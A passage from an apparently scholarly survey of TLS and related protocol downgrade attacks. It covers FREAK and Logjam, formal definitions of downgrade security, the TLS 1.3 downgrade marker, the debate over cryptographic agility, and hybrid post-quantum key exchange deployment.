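Green reported that most of the affected servers with trusted certificates seemed to belong to content delivery networks, such as Akamai, which serve pages for many websites. That would explain the sudden fall in the first row, because a few companies could fix many servers at once. The last row hardly changed, even though the attack had been in the news all week.

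OpenSSL's developers had released a patch in January with little publicity. The first reports named only OpenSSL and Apple software, but further tests after the announcement found the same fault in Microsoft's library. This added Internet Explorer to the vulnerable browsers, which already included Safari and Android's browser. Firefox itself was safe, but some antivirus programs intercepted its connections using vulnerable code of their own.

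### Logjam

Fixing the FREAK bug did not protect a client against Logjam. An ordinary Diffie-Hellman handshake requires a ServerKeyExchange message, so even a perfect state machine has to accept one, and the export version of the message looks exactly the same. The server signs five values:

client random, server random, p, g, g^b mod p

Nothing in this list identifies the cipher suite, an omission that Wagner and Schneier had already exploited on paper in 1996. Adrian and colleagues used it as follows:

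1. The client sends a ClientHello that offers ordinary Diffie-Hellman. The attacker replaces the list of suites with export Diffie-Hellman.
2. The server chooses the export suite, and the attacker changes the ServerHello to show an ordinary one.
3. The server sends its certificate and its signed values, including a 512-bit prime p. The attacker forwards them unchanged.
4. The client checks the signature, which is genuine, and treats the values as ordinary Diffie-Hellman. It replies with g^a mod p.
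5. The attacker works out the server's secret number b from g^b mod p, and uses it to compute the shared secret g^(ab) mod p.
6. The attacker forges the server's Finished message and takes over the connection.

The client could have noticed that the prime was too short, but most popular browsers accepted any prime of 512 bits or more.

In both attacks, the client and server end up with different records of the same handshake:

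| | Client's record | Server's record | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FREAK** | Ordinary RSA, as the client offered | Export RSA, as the client seemed to request | The client encrypted its secret with a 512-bit RSA key |
| **Logjam** | Ordinary Diffie-Hellman, as the client offered | Export Diffie-Hellman, as the client seemed to request | The client used a 512-bit prime |

Step 5 of Logjam requires a discrete logarithm, the exponent that turns g into a given value modulo p. Most of the work of finding one depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it before choosing a victim. In the earlier Diffie-Hellman example, where p = 23 and g = 5, one stored result is enough to find the server's exponent b with a single multiplication. Suppose the attacker has already worked out that 5^16 mod 23 = 3, and then sees the server send 19, which is 5^b mod 23. Multiplying 19 by 5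 gives 95, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. So 5^(b+1) and 5^16 are equal modulo 23, and b is 15.

For large primes, Adrian and colleagues used the number field sieve, a much more elaborate method that also relies on a stored table of logarithms. Building the table for one 512-bit prime took about a week. The longest stage ran for 120 hours on a cluster of 36 machines, and the table took up about 2.5 gigabytes. After that, a single computer with 36 processor cores could find the secret number for a new connection in a median time of 70 seconds (range 34 to 206). Adrian and colleagues reported in an updated version of the paper that newer software and hardware had cut the week to about two days by 2019.

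A week of computing was worthwhile because many servers shared the same primes. In scans from March 2015, 8.4% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains supported export Diffie-Hellman. Of these, 82% used the Apache prime, and another 10% used a prime from an older Apache module. Among all servers with browser-trusted certificates, 4.9% supported export Diffie-Hellman, and the researchers estimated that an attacker could compromise typical connections to 3.4%.

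Logjam affected fewer servers than FREAK but was cheaper to use on a large scale. About 564,000 servers with trusted certificates used the Apache prime. If each server had used its own export RSA key instead, factoring all the keys at $104 apiece would have cost about $59 million, and each factored key would have become useless when its server restarted. The table for a Diffie-Hellman prime works for as long as anyone uses that prime.

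Seventy seconds is still a long time for a handshake. Command-line programs such as curl and git often have long time limits or none at all, so an attacker could hold their connections open for that long. The researchers kept Firefox connections open indefinitely by sending TLS warning messages, which restarted Firefox's timer and had no other effect. The other browsers they tested timed out after a minute.

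False Start removed the time limit for data that a browser sends before the handshake finishes. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) points out that browsers used False Start only with suites they considered strong, but judged a suite by its name and not by the size of the prime. In a Logjam attack the client still sees the name of a strong suite, so it sends its first request early, often with a password or cookie. The attacker can record the request and take as long as needed to decrypt it.

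Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes, and were moving toward a minimum of 1,024 bits. That stopped the researchers' version of the attack, but may not stop a government. In 2019 Adrian and colleagues estimated that special hardware costing roughly $13 million could build the table for one 1,024-bit prime in a year. According to their 2015 scans, an eavesdropper with a table for one such prime could have read typical connections to 17.9% of popular HTTPS sites. An attacker who could also force sites to choose Diffie-Hellman would have reached 37.1%. The researchers recommended that servers use primes of at least 2,048 bits.

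### Why the Finished check did not help

In both attacks, the client's and server's transcripts differ, so the server's Finished message would fail the client's check. The attacker blocks that message and sends its own, with a code computed over the messages the client saw.

To compute it, the attacker needs only the master secret. In Logjam it comes from the weakened exchange:

```
shared secret = g^(ab) mod p, where p has 512 bits
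master secret = KDF(shared secret, client random, server random)
Finished code = MAC(master secret, hash of the transcript)
```

Here KDF is a key derivation function, which turns a shared secret into keys. The random numbers travel unencrypted, so anyone who knows the shared secret can compute the other two lines. FREAK works the same way, except that the client encrypts the shared secret with the 512-bit RSA key. A correct Finished code shows that its sender knows the master secret and has seen the same messages as the client. Usually only the server can send one, but after a successful downgrade the attacker can too.

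The check is circular because its key comes from the exchange it is meant to protect. Bhargavan wrote in his slides *Protecting TLS from Legacy Crypto* that the protection "itself depends on downgradeable parameters". FREAK and Logjam succeed because they weaken the step that creates the master secret. A weak cipher alone does not cause this problem, since cracking a 40-bit session key does not reveal that secret.

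A signature made with the server's long-term key avoids the circularity if that key is strong, because the key exists before the negotiation begins. Adrian and colleagues noted that signing the name of the cipher suite along with the Diffie-Hellman values would have prevented Logjam. This fix is not available for ordinary RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2, where the server signs nothing during the handshake.

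### Three different faults

FREAK and Logjam both downgraded connections to a 512-bit key, but they exploited different mistakes, which different people had to fix.

Both attacks required a server with an export option still enabled, so its operator could stop them by disabling the export suites, even for visitors with vulnerable browsers. But this did not necessarily remove every weak key. Adrian and colleagues found 118 popular sites that used primes of 512 bits or less for ordinary Diffie-Hellman. The FBI's website was configured this way until April 2015, and the researchers decrypted test connections to it just by listening. An administrator who checked only the names of the enabled suites would have missed the problem.

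FREAK also needed a client that accepted an option it had not offered. Turning off export RSA in the browser's settings did not help, because the settings controlled only the client's offer and other code handled the server's reply. Only the library's developers could fix this. OpenSSL's state machine had grown over 17 years and relied on a shared data structure with about 100 changeable fields. Beurdouche and colleagues wrote a stricter state machine in about 500 lines, plus 250 for reading messages, and used the verification tool Frama-C to prove that it followed their specification of the allowed sequences. The proof did not cover the rest of OpenSSL or its cryptography. OpenSSL's developers later rewrote their state machine from scratch, partly because of this work.

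In Logjam, the client accepted a genuine signature that the server had made for export mode. The client followed the standard, but the standard gave it no way to tell an export signature from an ordinary one. FREAK also reused a signature from an export handshake, but a client that followed the standard would have rejected the message that carried it. A program that accepts another program's proof of cooperation could make the same mistake as a Logjam client if the proof does not specify which test it is for.

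Changing what the server signs would have required updating the protocol on both sides, but browser makers could reject short primes on their own, which protected their users at every server. Such a check works only against weaknesses that the client can recognize from the values it receives. A client can easily spot a 512-bit prime, but it can't tell from the length of a 1,024-bit prime whether someone has already built the table for it.

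## A definition of downgrade security, 2015–2018

Cryptographers had proved much of TLS secure before FREAK and Logjam appeared. In 2012, Tibor Jager and colleagues published the first full proof for an unmodified cipher suite, which covered signed Diffie-Hellman, and later work extended the result to most other suites. But each proof dealt with one suite in isolation, and by 2015 the standards listed more than 300 suites.

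A proof of this kind assumes both peers are running the same suite. In Logjam, the client runs ordinary Diffie-Hellman while the server runs the export version, and both versions rely on the same signing key. A proof about ordinary Diffie-Hellman does not cover that combination. Bhargavan and colleagues found similar gaps in the few studies that had modeled negotiation. Some allowed for weak algorithms but did not prove that peers would reach their preferred mode, and others considered only peers whose options were all secure.

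### Negotiation with separate keys

In 2015 Dowling and Stebila, in *Modelling ciphersuite and version negotiation in the TLS protocol*, extended the single-suite proofs to protocols that negotiate first and then run one of several suites or versions. They defined an optimality function, ω, which takes the two peers' lists and returns the option they ought to reach. For versions it is

ω(client's versions, server's versions) = the highest version on both lists

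For cipher suites, ω returns the first suite on the server's list that the client also supports. Negotiation is secure if an attacker cannot make the peers agree on a different suite.

Dowling and Stebila's main theorem requires that peers reach the best option when nobody interferes and that their authentication cover every negotiation message. If both conditions hold, an attacker is no more likely to force a bad choice than to break the authentication of the suite or version chosen. Ordinary TLS negotiation meets both conditions, but browser retries fail the second because each attempt starts a new transcript. The two also proved separately that the fallback signal, TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV, makes retries secure again.

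They also found that the signal can block an honest connection. Suppose a client supports TLS 1.2 and 1.0 but not 1.1, and a server supports TLS 1.1 and 1.0 but wrongly rejects any offer of 1.2. The client's first attempt fails, so it retries with TLS 1.0 and includes the signal. The server refuses because it supports a higher version, TLS 1.1, even though TLS 1.0 is the highest version both support.

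The theorem assumes that a server has a separate long-term key for each cipher suite. This rules out Logjam, because the client would reject a signature made with the export suite's key. But Dowling and Stebila knew of no web server software that let operators assign keys this way, so the result did not apply to TLS as people ran it.

### The 2016 definition

Bhargavan and colleagues' model allows peers to reuse keys across modes and to support options that an attacker can break. It treats a protocol as a collection of sessions, each of which is one party's run of the protocol. A session starts with a fixed configuration, which lists the versions, algorithms and keys that the party accepts. It later gains an identifier and a mode, and is marked complete when it finishes. Two sessions are partners if they have opposite roles and the same identifier. In TLS, the pair of random numbers in the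 hello messages can serve as the identifier.

The function Nego gives the mode that two configurations should produce without interference. The framework adds a downgrade-protection predicate, DP, which is true for the pairs of configurations the protocol is supposed to protect. Peers for which DP is false can still connect, but they are not guaranteed the mode that Nego gives. DP depends only on the configurations and on whether the long-term keys are honest, meaning that the attacker does not control them. It cannot depend on how the negotiation went, because the attacker may have influenced it.

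The framework then defines two properties.

- **Negotiation correctness.** If a session completes in some mode, there must be a possible peer configuration for which Nego gives that mode. A party therefore never ends up in a mode that it has disabled. The clients vulnerable to FREAK lacked this property, because they accepted export keys without offering export suites.
- **Downgrade security.** An attacker has only a negligible chance of making a protected session complete in a mode other than the one Nego gives.

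In symbols, a client session C counts as downgraded if it completes, has a partner S, and

DP(config_C, config_S) is true, but mode_C ≠ Nego(config_C, config_S)

The TLS 1.3 standard refers to these two definitions when it states its goal of downgrade protection, according to *TLS 1.3 Overview of Security Properties*.

### One strong group and one weak group

Bhargavan and colleagues illustrate the definition with SIGMA-N, which adds a simple negotiation step to SIGMA, a key exchange that uses signatures and MACs. The parties, A and B, negotiate a Diffie-Hellman group, which here means the public numbers p and g.

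1. A sends a list of the groups it supports.
2. B chooses a group G from the list and sends G and g^y.
3. A sends its name, g^x, a signature over G, g^y and g^x, and a MAC over its name.
4. B sends its name, a signature over the same three values, and a MAC over its name.

Both sides derive their keys from g^(xy). Their signatures cover the chosen group but not the list it came from.

Suppose A and B each support a strong group and a weak one, and prefer the strong one. A man in the middle changes A's list from [strong, weak] to [weak]. B chooses the weak group, and A accepts it because it was on the original list. The attacker forwards the other messages unchanged. Both signatures are valid because A and B are both using the weak group. The attacker then works out y from g^y and computes the keys. If the weak group were the earlier example with p = 23 and g = 5, and the public values were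 8 and 19, the attacker would need to try at most 22 exponents to find the shared secret, 2.

This attack is easier than Logjam, in which the attacker must find the secret in time to forge a Finished message. No message in SIGMA-N covers A's list, so the attacker has nothing to forge and can record the exchange and break the keys years later.

SIGMA-N also meets the usual standards for authentication, because A and B each talk to the right partner and agree on the group. Downgrade security needs its own definition because a protocol can meet those standards even when A and B agree on the wrong group.

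To stop the attack, A signs the list it sent, and B signs the list it received together with its choice. In the example, A's signature covers [strong, weak], but B received [weak], so the signature does not match and B ends the connection. The attacker cannot forge A's signature on the shorter list, and cannot reuse an old signature because each one also covers values created for that connection. A and B can keep the weak group enabled, since the signatures depend on long-term keys and not on the group.

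Without this repair, SIGMA-N is downgrade secure only for peers that have at most one group in common, because the attacker then has no choice of group. Bhargavan and colleagues also consider a looser version of Nego that returns every group the peers share and accepts any of them. The original SIGMA-N satisfies that version, even though an attacker can still pick the weak group. A reader therefore needs to check which outcomes Nego allows and which peers DP includes before relying on a proof of downgrade security.

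### When a weak mode does no harm

The framework's first theorem explains why peers can sometimes leave a weak mode enabled. Take a set of configurations in which DP holds for every pair, and let N be the set of modes that those pairs would reach without interference. If the protocol is downgrade secure, a weakness in a mode outside N does not help an attacker, because no protected session will complete in that mode. In the theorem, the attacker's chance of breaking authentication is at most the sum of three probabilities:

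P(a session completes without a partner) + P(a downgrade) + P(breaking authentication in a mode meant to be secure)

A similar theorem covers the secrecy of session keys. An operator who learns of an attack on one mode can therefore change the settings so that honest peers no longer select that mode, without having to remove it everywhere.

In the repaired SIGMA-N, A and B can both keep supporting the weak group because they will always choose the strong one. But if A also connects to a third party that supports only the weak group, those two will select it even without an attacker. The weak group then belongs to N, and the theorem does not cover that connection.

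A party with strict settings can sometimes protect a peer with weak ones. A browser that rejects short Diffie-Hellman primes is safe from Logjam even when the server still supports export suites. But Bhargavan and colleagues say that no cryptographic method can protect two parties that both enable an entirely insecure mode. Both points are consistent with the theorem. A weak group leaves the signatures intact, so the peers can still use them to compare records. If both peers also accept a scheme whose signatures anyone can forge, an attacker can select that scheme and sign a false record for each of them, so DP has to exclude such a pair.

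The guarantee also assumes an honest partner. A session without a partner cannot count as downgraded, so an attacker who impersonated the server would not violate the definition. The theorem therefore separately requires "partnering security", which ensures that a completed session has a partner. That partner must also follow the protocol and negotiate from its real configuration. If a peer falsely claims to support only a weak option, choosing that option is the correct response. The definition does not address this kind of opponent, which a player faces in a program game.

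### Verdicts on four protocols

Bhargavan and colleagues applied the definition to four widely used protocols. They reduced each one to the messages that determine the mode, then looked for an attack or a proof of downgrade security. An attack on the reduced version might not work against the full protocol, so they had to check any attack they found against the full version.

| Protocol | Purpose | What the peers fail to protect | Downgrade secure? |
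|---|---|---|---|
| SSH 2 with public-key login | Remote login | Nothing that determines the mode | Yes |
| IKEv1 | Setting up IPsec connections | The responder's choice | No |
| IKEv2 | Setting up IPsec connections | The initiator's offer, which the responder does not sign | No |
| ZRTP | Encrypted voice calls | The protocol version | No |
| TLS 1.0 to 1.2 | Web and other traffic | The cipher suite, if the attacker can break the key exchange | Only if the peers restrict themselves to strong options |

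In SSH, the client and server both sign a hash that includes both sides' lists of algorithms. The proof limits an attacker's chance of success to the sum of three small probabilities: that two sessions use the same random number, that two different transcripts have the same hash, and that someone forges a signature. With n sessions and SSH's 128-bit random numbers, the first is at most n²/2^128, or about 3 in 10^15 after a trillion sessions. None of the three depends on the strength of the key exchange. However, the proof assumes that the server requires public-key login and does not rule out a downgrade from public-key login to a password.

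Both versions of the Internet Key Exchange (IKE) are open to downgrade attacks. In the IKEv1 mode that Bhargavan and colleagues examined most closely, the MACs cover the initiator's list of proposals but not the responder's choice, so an attacker can replace that choice with a weaker one from the list. In IKEv2 the responder signs its own choice but not the list it received, so an attacker can shorten the list, as in SIGMA-N. Software that fails to connect with IKEv2 may also fall back to IKEv1, and it cannot detect whether an attacker caused the failure. The IKEv2 standard describes this problem and recommends logging the event.

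A fix for IKEv2 was still in draft ten years later. *Downgrade Prevention for the Internet Key Exchange Protocol Version 2 (IKEv2)* (Smyslov and Patton, 2026) proposes that each peer authenticate both opening messages. Each peer announces support for this in its own opening message. If an attacker deletes the initiator's announcement, the responder uses the old form of authentication. The initiator has seen the responder's announcement and expects the new form, so the connection fails. The attacker cannot delete the responder's announcement either, because the responder signs the message that contains it.

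The attack on IKEv2 is hard to carry out because the attacker must break the weak key exchange while the connection is being set up, and must also hold the long-term key of one of the peers or of someone else the responder would accept. Smyslov and Patton consider the attack more relevant now because of the move to quantum-resistant cryptography. Operators used to disable an algorithm once it became insecure, but during the transition they have to run old and new methods side by side.

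In ZRTP, the two callers compare a short string computed from their session key to check that nobody is intercepting the call. The calculation leaves out the protocol version, so an attacker can make both phones use an older version and the strings will still match. Including every negotiation message in the calculation would fix this.

In TLS 1.2, clients are exposed to downgrade attacks because the server's signature does not cover the cipher suite. A server that requires client certificates is protected if it accepts only strong signature and hash algorithms, because the client signs the whole transcript up to that point, but most websites do not ask visitors for certificates. Bhargavan and colleagues also found downgrade attacks that were still possible in a draft of TLS 1.3, and worked with its designers on changes to prevent them.

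### Three ways to protect a negotiation

The protocols rely on three general methods, which Bhargavan and colleagues call patterns.

Peers can protect the negotiation by signing the offers and the choice with strong long-term keys, as in SSH. They need a reliable way to know each other's keys, and they may lose deniability, which is the ability to deny later that they took part. Bhargavan and colleagues suspect that IKEv2's designers left the other side's messages out of each peer's signature partly to preserve deniability.

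After negotiating, the peers use their new shared secret to confirm that their transcripts match, as in the Finished messages of TLS, so the check doesn't protect them if an attacker can break the key exchange first.

Gupta and Rana (2026), in *Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment*, use the same method for small devices that combine a traditional key exchange with a quantum-resistant one. They compared two ways of deriving the session key:

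```
plain:  K = KDF(new secret, old secret)
bound:  K = KDF(label, new secret, old secret, hash of transcript)
```

In tests, an attacker who deleted the quantum-resistant option from both sides' offers always succeeded against the plain version. With the bound version, the two sides derived different keys and the handshake always failed. The change requires each device to compute one extra hash and adds nothing to the messages. The model assumes two honest parties and an attacker who cannot break the underlying key exchanges. An attacker who could break the traditional exchange during the handshake could compute the key and forge the confirmation, as in Logjam.

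With whitelisting, a party accepts only modes from an approved list. If every mode it could negotiate provides secure authentication, the protocol is downgrade secure for that party. Dowling and Stebila's result is a special case of this condition. The peer does not have to change anything, but the party can no longer connect to peers that support only unapproved modes. The list also has to be specific enough, unlike the one for False Start, which left out the size of the prime.

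### A taxonomy of fifteen attacks

Alashwali and Rasmussen took a less formal approach in 2018 and classified fifteen published attacks on TLS and on protocols that use it. They assumed an external man in the middle and asked what the attacker downgraded, what kind of flaw made this possible, how the attacker interfered with the messages, and how much damage resulted. Five of the attacks show the range:

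| Attack | Target | Flaw | Method | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | Algorithm | Implementation | Changing messages | Broken |
| Logjam | Algorithm | Protocol design | Changing messages | Broken |
| Forward secrecy rollback | Algorithm | Implementation | Dropping a message | Weakened |
| DROWN | Algorithm | Trust between servers | Changing messages | Broken |
| STARTTLS stripping | TLS itself | Protocol design | Changing messages | Broken |

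In the forward secrecy rollback, described earlier, a client uses the server's long-term key instead of a fresh one. DROWN, from 2016, exploits a key that a modern server shares with another server still running SSL 2.0. The attacker can send queries to the old server to decrypt a secret that a client encrypted for the modern one. In the version that Alashwali and Rasmussen classify, the attacker first forces the connection to use RSA key exchange. A server with sound settings can therefore be vulnerable because SSL 2.0 is enabled on a different machine that shares its key.

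Mail servers use the STARTTLS command to switch an unencrypted connection to TLS. Many continue without encryption if the switch fails, so an attacker who corrupts the command can keep the connection unencrypted. Alashwali and Rasmussen cite a survey that found corrupted STARTTLS commands affecting more than 41,000 mail servers.

They rated the damage as broken security in thirteen of the fifteen cases and weakened security in the other two. However, nine of the attacks had no working implementation, and for these they mostly assumed the worst case. The ratings are therefore a better guide to the harm a downgrade could do than to the harm such attacks usually cause.

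## TLS 1.3 and the dispute over keeping old options, 2018–2026

Rescorla (2018) published the TLS 1.3 standard three years after FREAK and Logjam. The standard removed the algorithms those attacks had exploited, made the server sign the whole handshake, and added a marker that lets a client detect when an attacker has forced it back to TLS 1.2. The July 2026 revision keeps the same version number and tightens some rules.

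### Fewer options and a longer signature

TLS 1.3 has no export suites and no RSA key exchange. A server can't supply its own Diffie-Hellman prime the way the Apache servers did in Logjam. It has to pick from a fixed list of groups, and the shortest prime on that list has 2,048 bits. Rescorla defines only five cipher suites, each consisting of an encryption algorithm and a hash. The peers choose the group and the signature algorithm separately.

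In TLS 1.3, the server's signature covers every handshake message sent before it, including the client's offer and the server's choice. The attacker in Logjam had to change both. The same changes would now make the client's record of the handshake differ from the one the server signed, so the signature check would fail. This fixes the flaw in SIGMA-N, and the protection holds even if the attacker breaks the key exchange.

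Bhargavan and colleagues found that this signature was not enough on its own. Draft 10 of TLS 1.3 included it, but an attacker could still make peers use a group they would not have chosen, or an older version of the protocol.

A TLS 1.3 client guesses which group the server will want and sends a Diffie-Hellman value for it, called a key share, in its first message. If the guess is wrong, the server replies with a HelloRetryRequest that names another group, and the client tries again. This left the choice of group open to attack, because an attacker could forge the request. In the published standard, the first attempt and the request both stay in the handshake transcript, so the client detects a forged request when it checks the server's signature. The client also ends the connection if it receives a second HelloRetryRequest.

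A TLS 1.3 client writes "TLS 1.2" in the old version field and lists the versions it supports in an extension, which older servers should ignore. This is meant to avoid the version errors that had led browsers to retry with an older version. Some faulty servers also reject unfamiliar extensions, but Rescorla still recommends against such retries.

### The marker in the server's random number

Draft 10 could not prevent a downgrade to TLS 1.2 because the TLS 1.2 handshake does not contain the new signature. Draft 11 solved this with a marker that Bhargavan and colleagues helped design. It resembles the marker Kocher devised against downgrades to SSL 2.0, but the server rather than the client sends it.

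A server that supports TLS 1.3 but is about to use TLS 1.2 ends its 32-byte random number with these eight bytes:

```
44 4F 57 4E 47 52 44 01
```

Suppose a client and a server both support TLS 1.3 and 1.2, and a man in the middle wants them to use 1.2. If the attacker gets the server to choose 1.2, the server ends the random value in its reply with eight fixed bytes. The first seven spell "DOWNGRD" in ASCII, and the last is 01 for TLS 1.2 or 00 for older versions.

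1. The attacker deletes the extension that lists the client's versions. Only the old field remains, and it contains "TLS 1.2".
2. The server treats the client as an older one and chooses TLS 1.2. It puts the marker in its random number.
3. If the attacker forwards the marker unchanged, the client finds it and ends the connection.
4. If the attacker alters the marker, the server's signature on its Diffie-Hellman values fails, because it also covers the random numbers.

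The marker also exposes a forced retry. When a client that supports TLS 1.3 has fallen back to offering 1.2, the marker shows that the server supports 1.3 too. A server without TLS 1.3 would produce the same eight bytes by chance about once in 1.8 × 10^19 connections.

The marker gives no extra protection if the connection uses RSA key exchange, which TLS 1.2 still allows. This exchange includes no server signature, so only the Finished check protects the marker, and an attacker who can decrypt the client's secret in time can forge that check, as in FREAK. A client can avoid this weakness by refusing RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2. *Transport Layer Security (tls) Internet Drafts* lists a January 2026 proposal to deprecate obsolete key exchange methods in TLS 1.2.

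Programmers can also leave the marker out by mistake. A Mozilla bug report quotes a test in which a server failed to set it for TLS 1.0 and 1.1. Clients that support nothing newer than TLS 1.2 should check for the 00 form of the marker, but Rescorla notes that many do not, because the rule is newer than their software.

### Retiring TLS 1.0 and 1.1

Moriarty and Farrell (2021), in *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1*, prohibited both versions, 13 years after TLS 1.2 had replaced them. One of their reasons was that the old versions protect the handshake transcript with the hash function SHA-1. They wrote that an attacker who could perform 2^77 operations could carry out a downgrade. That is too much work for an ordinary criminal, but the current TLS standard rules out ciphers with a strength below 112 bits, and 2^112 operations is about 34 billion times as much work.

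In TLS 1.0 and 1.1, peers could negotiate the cipher but not a stronger hash for their signatures, so they could replace SHA-1 only by moving to a newer version of the protocol.

The ban also removed the need for TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV, the signal that browsers had added to their retries. With the older versions gone, the only possible downgrade is from TLS 1.3 to 1.2, and any two peers at risk of it support 1.3 and therefore the marker. Moriarty and Farrell declared the signal obsolete. They acknowledged that systems without TLS 1.2 would lose their connections, and advised operators to weigh that loss against the risk when deciding how quickly to comply.

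### Replacing an algorithm or replacing the protocol

Protocol designers disagree about how much choice to build into a protocol. Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm without replacing the protocol that uses it. Housley (2015), in *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms*, argues that protocols need this ability because designers should expect every algorithm to become obsolete eventually. His guidelines are official advice from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the TLS standards.

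Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, a paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If a protocol's messages do not identify the algorithm in use, changing the algorithm requires a new protocol version, which usually takes a standards body a lot of work.

The response to the attacks of 2015 supports this view. Operators could disable export suites in their settings because their servers already supported better ones. Bhargavan and colleagues add that when a protocol offers too little choice, application developers invent their own negotiation, as browser makers did with their retries. This is a strong argument for agility, since designers can authenticate a negotiation they build into the protocol.

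The designers of some newer protocols prefer a fixed suite. WireGuard, Jason Donenfeld's protocol for virtual private networks, uses one key exchange (Curve25519), one cipher (ChaCha20-Poly1305) and one hash function (BLAKE2s). If any of them breaks, the developers must release a new version and every user must install it, but a man in the middle has no list of algorithms to shorten. Bhargavan and colleagues describe protocols with a single mode as obviously downgrade secure. With a fixed suite, programmers also don't have to combine several kinds of handshake in one state machine, as they did in the code that had the FREAK bug.

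Supporters of fixed suites can also point to how slowly people abandon old algorithms. NIST standardized the AES cipher in 2001 but did not disallow its predecessor, Triple DES, until 2024. Researchers found a weakness in SHA-1 in 2005, and NIST now recommends moving off it completely by the end of 2030. Some of that delay came from systems that were hard to change, and more agility would have reduced it. But Housley concedes that people keep flawed algorithms far too long even where they could disable them, because they fear losing connections. Barker and colleagues say that removing an algorithm often takes social pressure, and cite Andrei Popov's campaign against RC4, which browsers still supported.

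| When an algorithm breaks | TLS 1.3 | WireGuard |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Operators disable it, if their peers support another | Developers release a new version |
| Peers that do not change | May keep using the broken algorithm with one another | Keep using the broken algorithm with one another |
| Connections between updated and old peers | Work if both support another algorithm | Fail, unless the updated peer also runs the old version |
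| What an attacker can try to influence | The choice of algorithm | The choice of version, if a peer runs both |

Four of the five TLS 1.3 cipher suites use AES. If someone broke AES, a website could disable those four and continue with ChaCha20-Poly1305, losing only the visitors whose software lacked it. WireGuard supports only ChaCha20-Poly1305, so if that were broken, its users would have to update their software rather than change a setting. A company with 100 machines might update them all in one evening, but a browser maker cannot update millions of websites that belong to other people.

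During a longer changeover, WireGuard users would have to run the old and new versions side by side. Their software would then need to choose between the two, and that choice would need protection, just as the choice between SSL 2.0 and SSL 3.0 did. A fixed suite therefore avoids downgrades only while a single version is in use.

Algorithm agility has a similar weak point. Housley warns that if the algorithm protecting the negotiation is flawed, an attacker may be able to influence every other choice, so designers must be able to replace that algorithm too. SHA-1 in TLS 1.0 and 1.1 is an example of such an algorithm.

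A fixed suite makes sense when one organization controls both ends of the connection. On the web, where nobody does, negotiation is worth its risks if the list of options is short and a strong signature covers it. TLS 1.3 follows this approach. It has five cipher suites, down from the more than 300 that had accumulated by 2015, which brings it closer to a fixed suite.

### Hybrid key exchange

The move to post-quantum cryptography tests agility more than any earlier transition did. Barker and colleagues point out that earlier transitions replaced one algorithm at a time, while this one has to replace all the public-key algorithms in use. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break RSA and Diffie-Hellman, including the elliptic-curve forms. Nobody has built one yet, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once one exists.

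The replacements are newer, so researchers have had less time to look for flaws in them. Many systems therefore use a hybrid key exchange, which runs an old method and a new one together. A common choice in TLS is X25519MLKEM768, which combines X25519, an elliptic-curve form of Diffie-Hellman, with ML-KEM, a post-quantum method.

1. The client sends an X25519 public value and an ML-KEM public key.
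2. The server replies with its own X25519 value, and uses the ML-KEM key to produce a second shared secret in a form that only the client can recover.
3. Both sides now have two secrets and derive their session keys from the two together.

An attacker who learns only one of the secrets still cannot compute the keys. A hybrid therefore has the opposite effect from a list of alternatives that an attacker can choose from:

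```
hybrid:             attacker must break old AND new
attacker's choice:  attacker must break old OR  new
```

Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will break the old method within some period and a 10% chance that someone will break the new one. If the two events are independent, the chance that an attacker can break both, and so defeat a hybrid, is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. The chance that an attacker can break at least one is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. Even if the events are related, the chance of breaking both cannot exceed 10%, and the chance of breaking at least one cannot fall below 20%. Adding a method to a hybrid can therefore only make the attacker's task harder, as long as the software combines the secrets correctly, while adding one to a list that the attacker controls can only make it easier.

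Hybrids also have drawbacks. Barker and colleagues warn that they make protocols more complex, and that users may face a second transition when the old half is no longer acceptable. Post-quantum algorithms can also need much more space. An ML-DSA signature, one of the new standards, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for an RSA signature of roughly the same strength against ordinary computers.

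A server that supports a hybrid key exchange usually also accepts X25519 alone, so that older clients can connect. For now, the TLS 1.3 signature prevents an attacker from forcing X25519 alone on a client that supports the hybrid, because forging the signature would take a quantum computer. But if the client does not support the server's hybrid, or the server's settings favor X25519 alone, the two will use it even without an attack.

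### Servers whose clients miss the protection

Han (2026), in *Nothing Breaks*, built server configurations in a laboratory and connected different clients to them to compare the protection that a configuration declares with the protection that clients receive. The tests show how the two can differ, but not how often they do on the internet. For a sense of scale, Han cites a 2026 survey by Dubey and Varshney that found hybrid support at 49.3% of 32,011 domains.

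In Han's test, a correctly configured Nginx web server offered both ordinary key exchange and X25519MLKEM768, a hybrid of ordinary and post-quantum key exchange. The scanning tool testssl.sh simulated 33 kinds of client, and only 7 would have used the hybrid. Han then replaced the hybrid with ML-KEM alone, a seemingly stricter setting. None of the 33 would then have received post-quantum protection, because they shared only an ordinary key exchange with the server. The simulated clients are not weighted by how many people use them, so these counts do not estimate the share of real traffic that would be protected.

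In another test, two websites shared one Nginx server, and Han enabled the hybrid only for the second. Connections to the second site still used ordinary key exchange. OpenSSL fixes the list of groups before it processes the name of the requested site, so the default site's settings apply to both. Nginx accepted the configuration as valid, and its full configuration printout included the unused hybrid setting.

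Security scanners can also miss such losses. When Han removed the hybrid from a working server, testssl.sh recorded the change in one detailed field but left the overall grade at A+. An operator who looked only at the grade would not learn that the post-quantum protection was gone. Shortening the server's RSA key to 1,024 bits did lower the grade, to B.

Testing a server with a real client is more reliable, but the result depends on the client. Han examined 13 releases of SSH client software, 11 of which supported a post-quantum method. Some had a hybrid based on ML-KEM, some had one based on the NTRU Prime algorithm, and others had both. Han set up a server with both hybrids and then removed each in turn. The table shows which hybrid each client received.

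| Server's hybrids | OpenSSH 9.6 | OpenSSH 10.5 | Go | AsyncSSH | Dropbear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | NTRU Prime | ML-KEM | ML-KEM | ML-KEM | NTRU Prime |
| NTRU Prime only | NTRU Prime | NTRU Prime | None | None | NTRU Prime |
| ML-KEM only | None | ML-KEM | ML-KEM | ML-KEM | ML-KEM |

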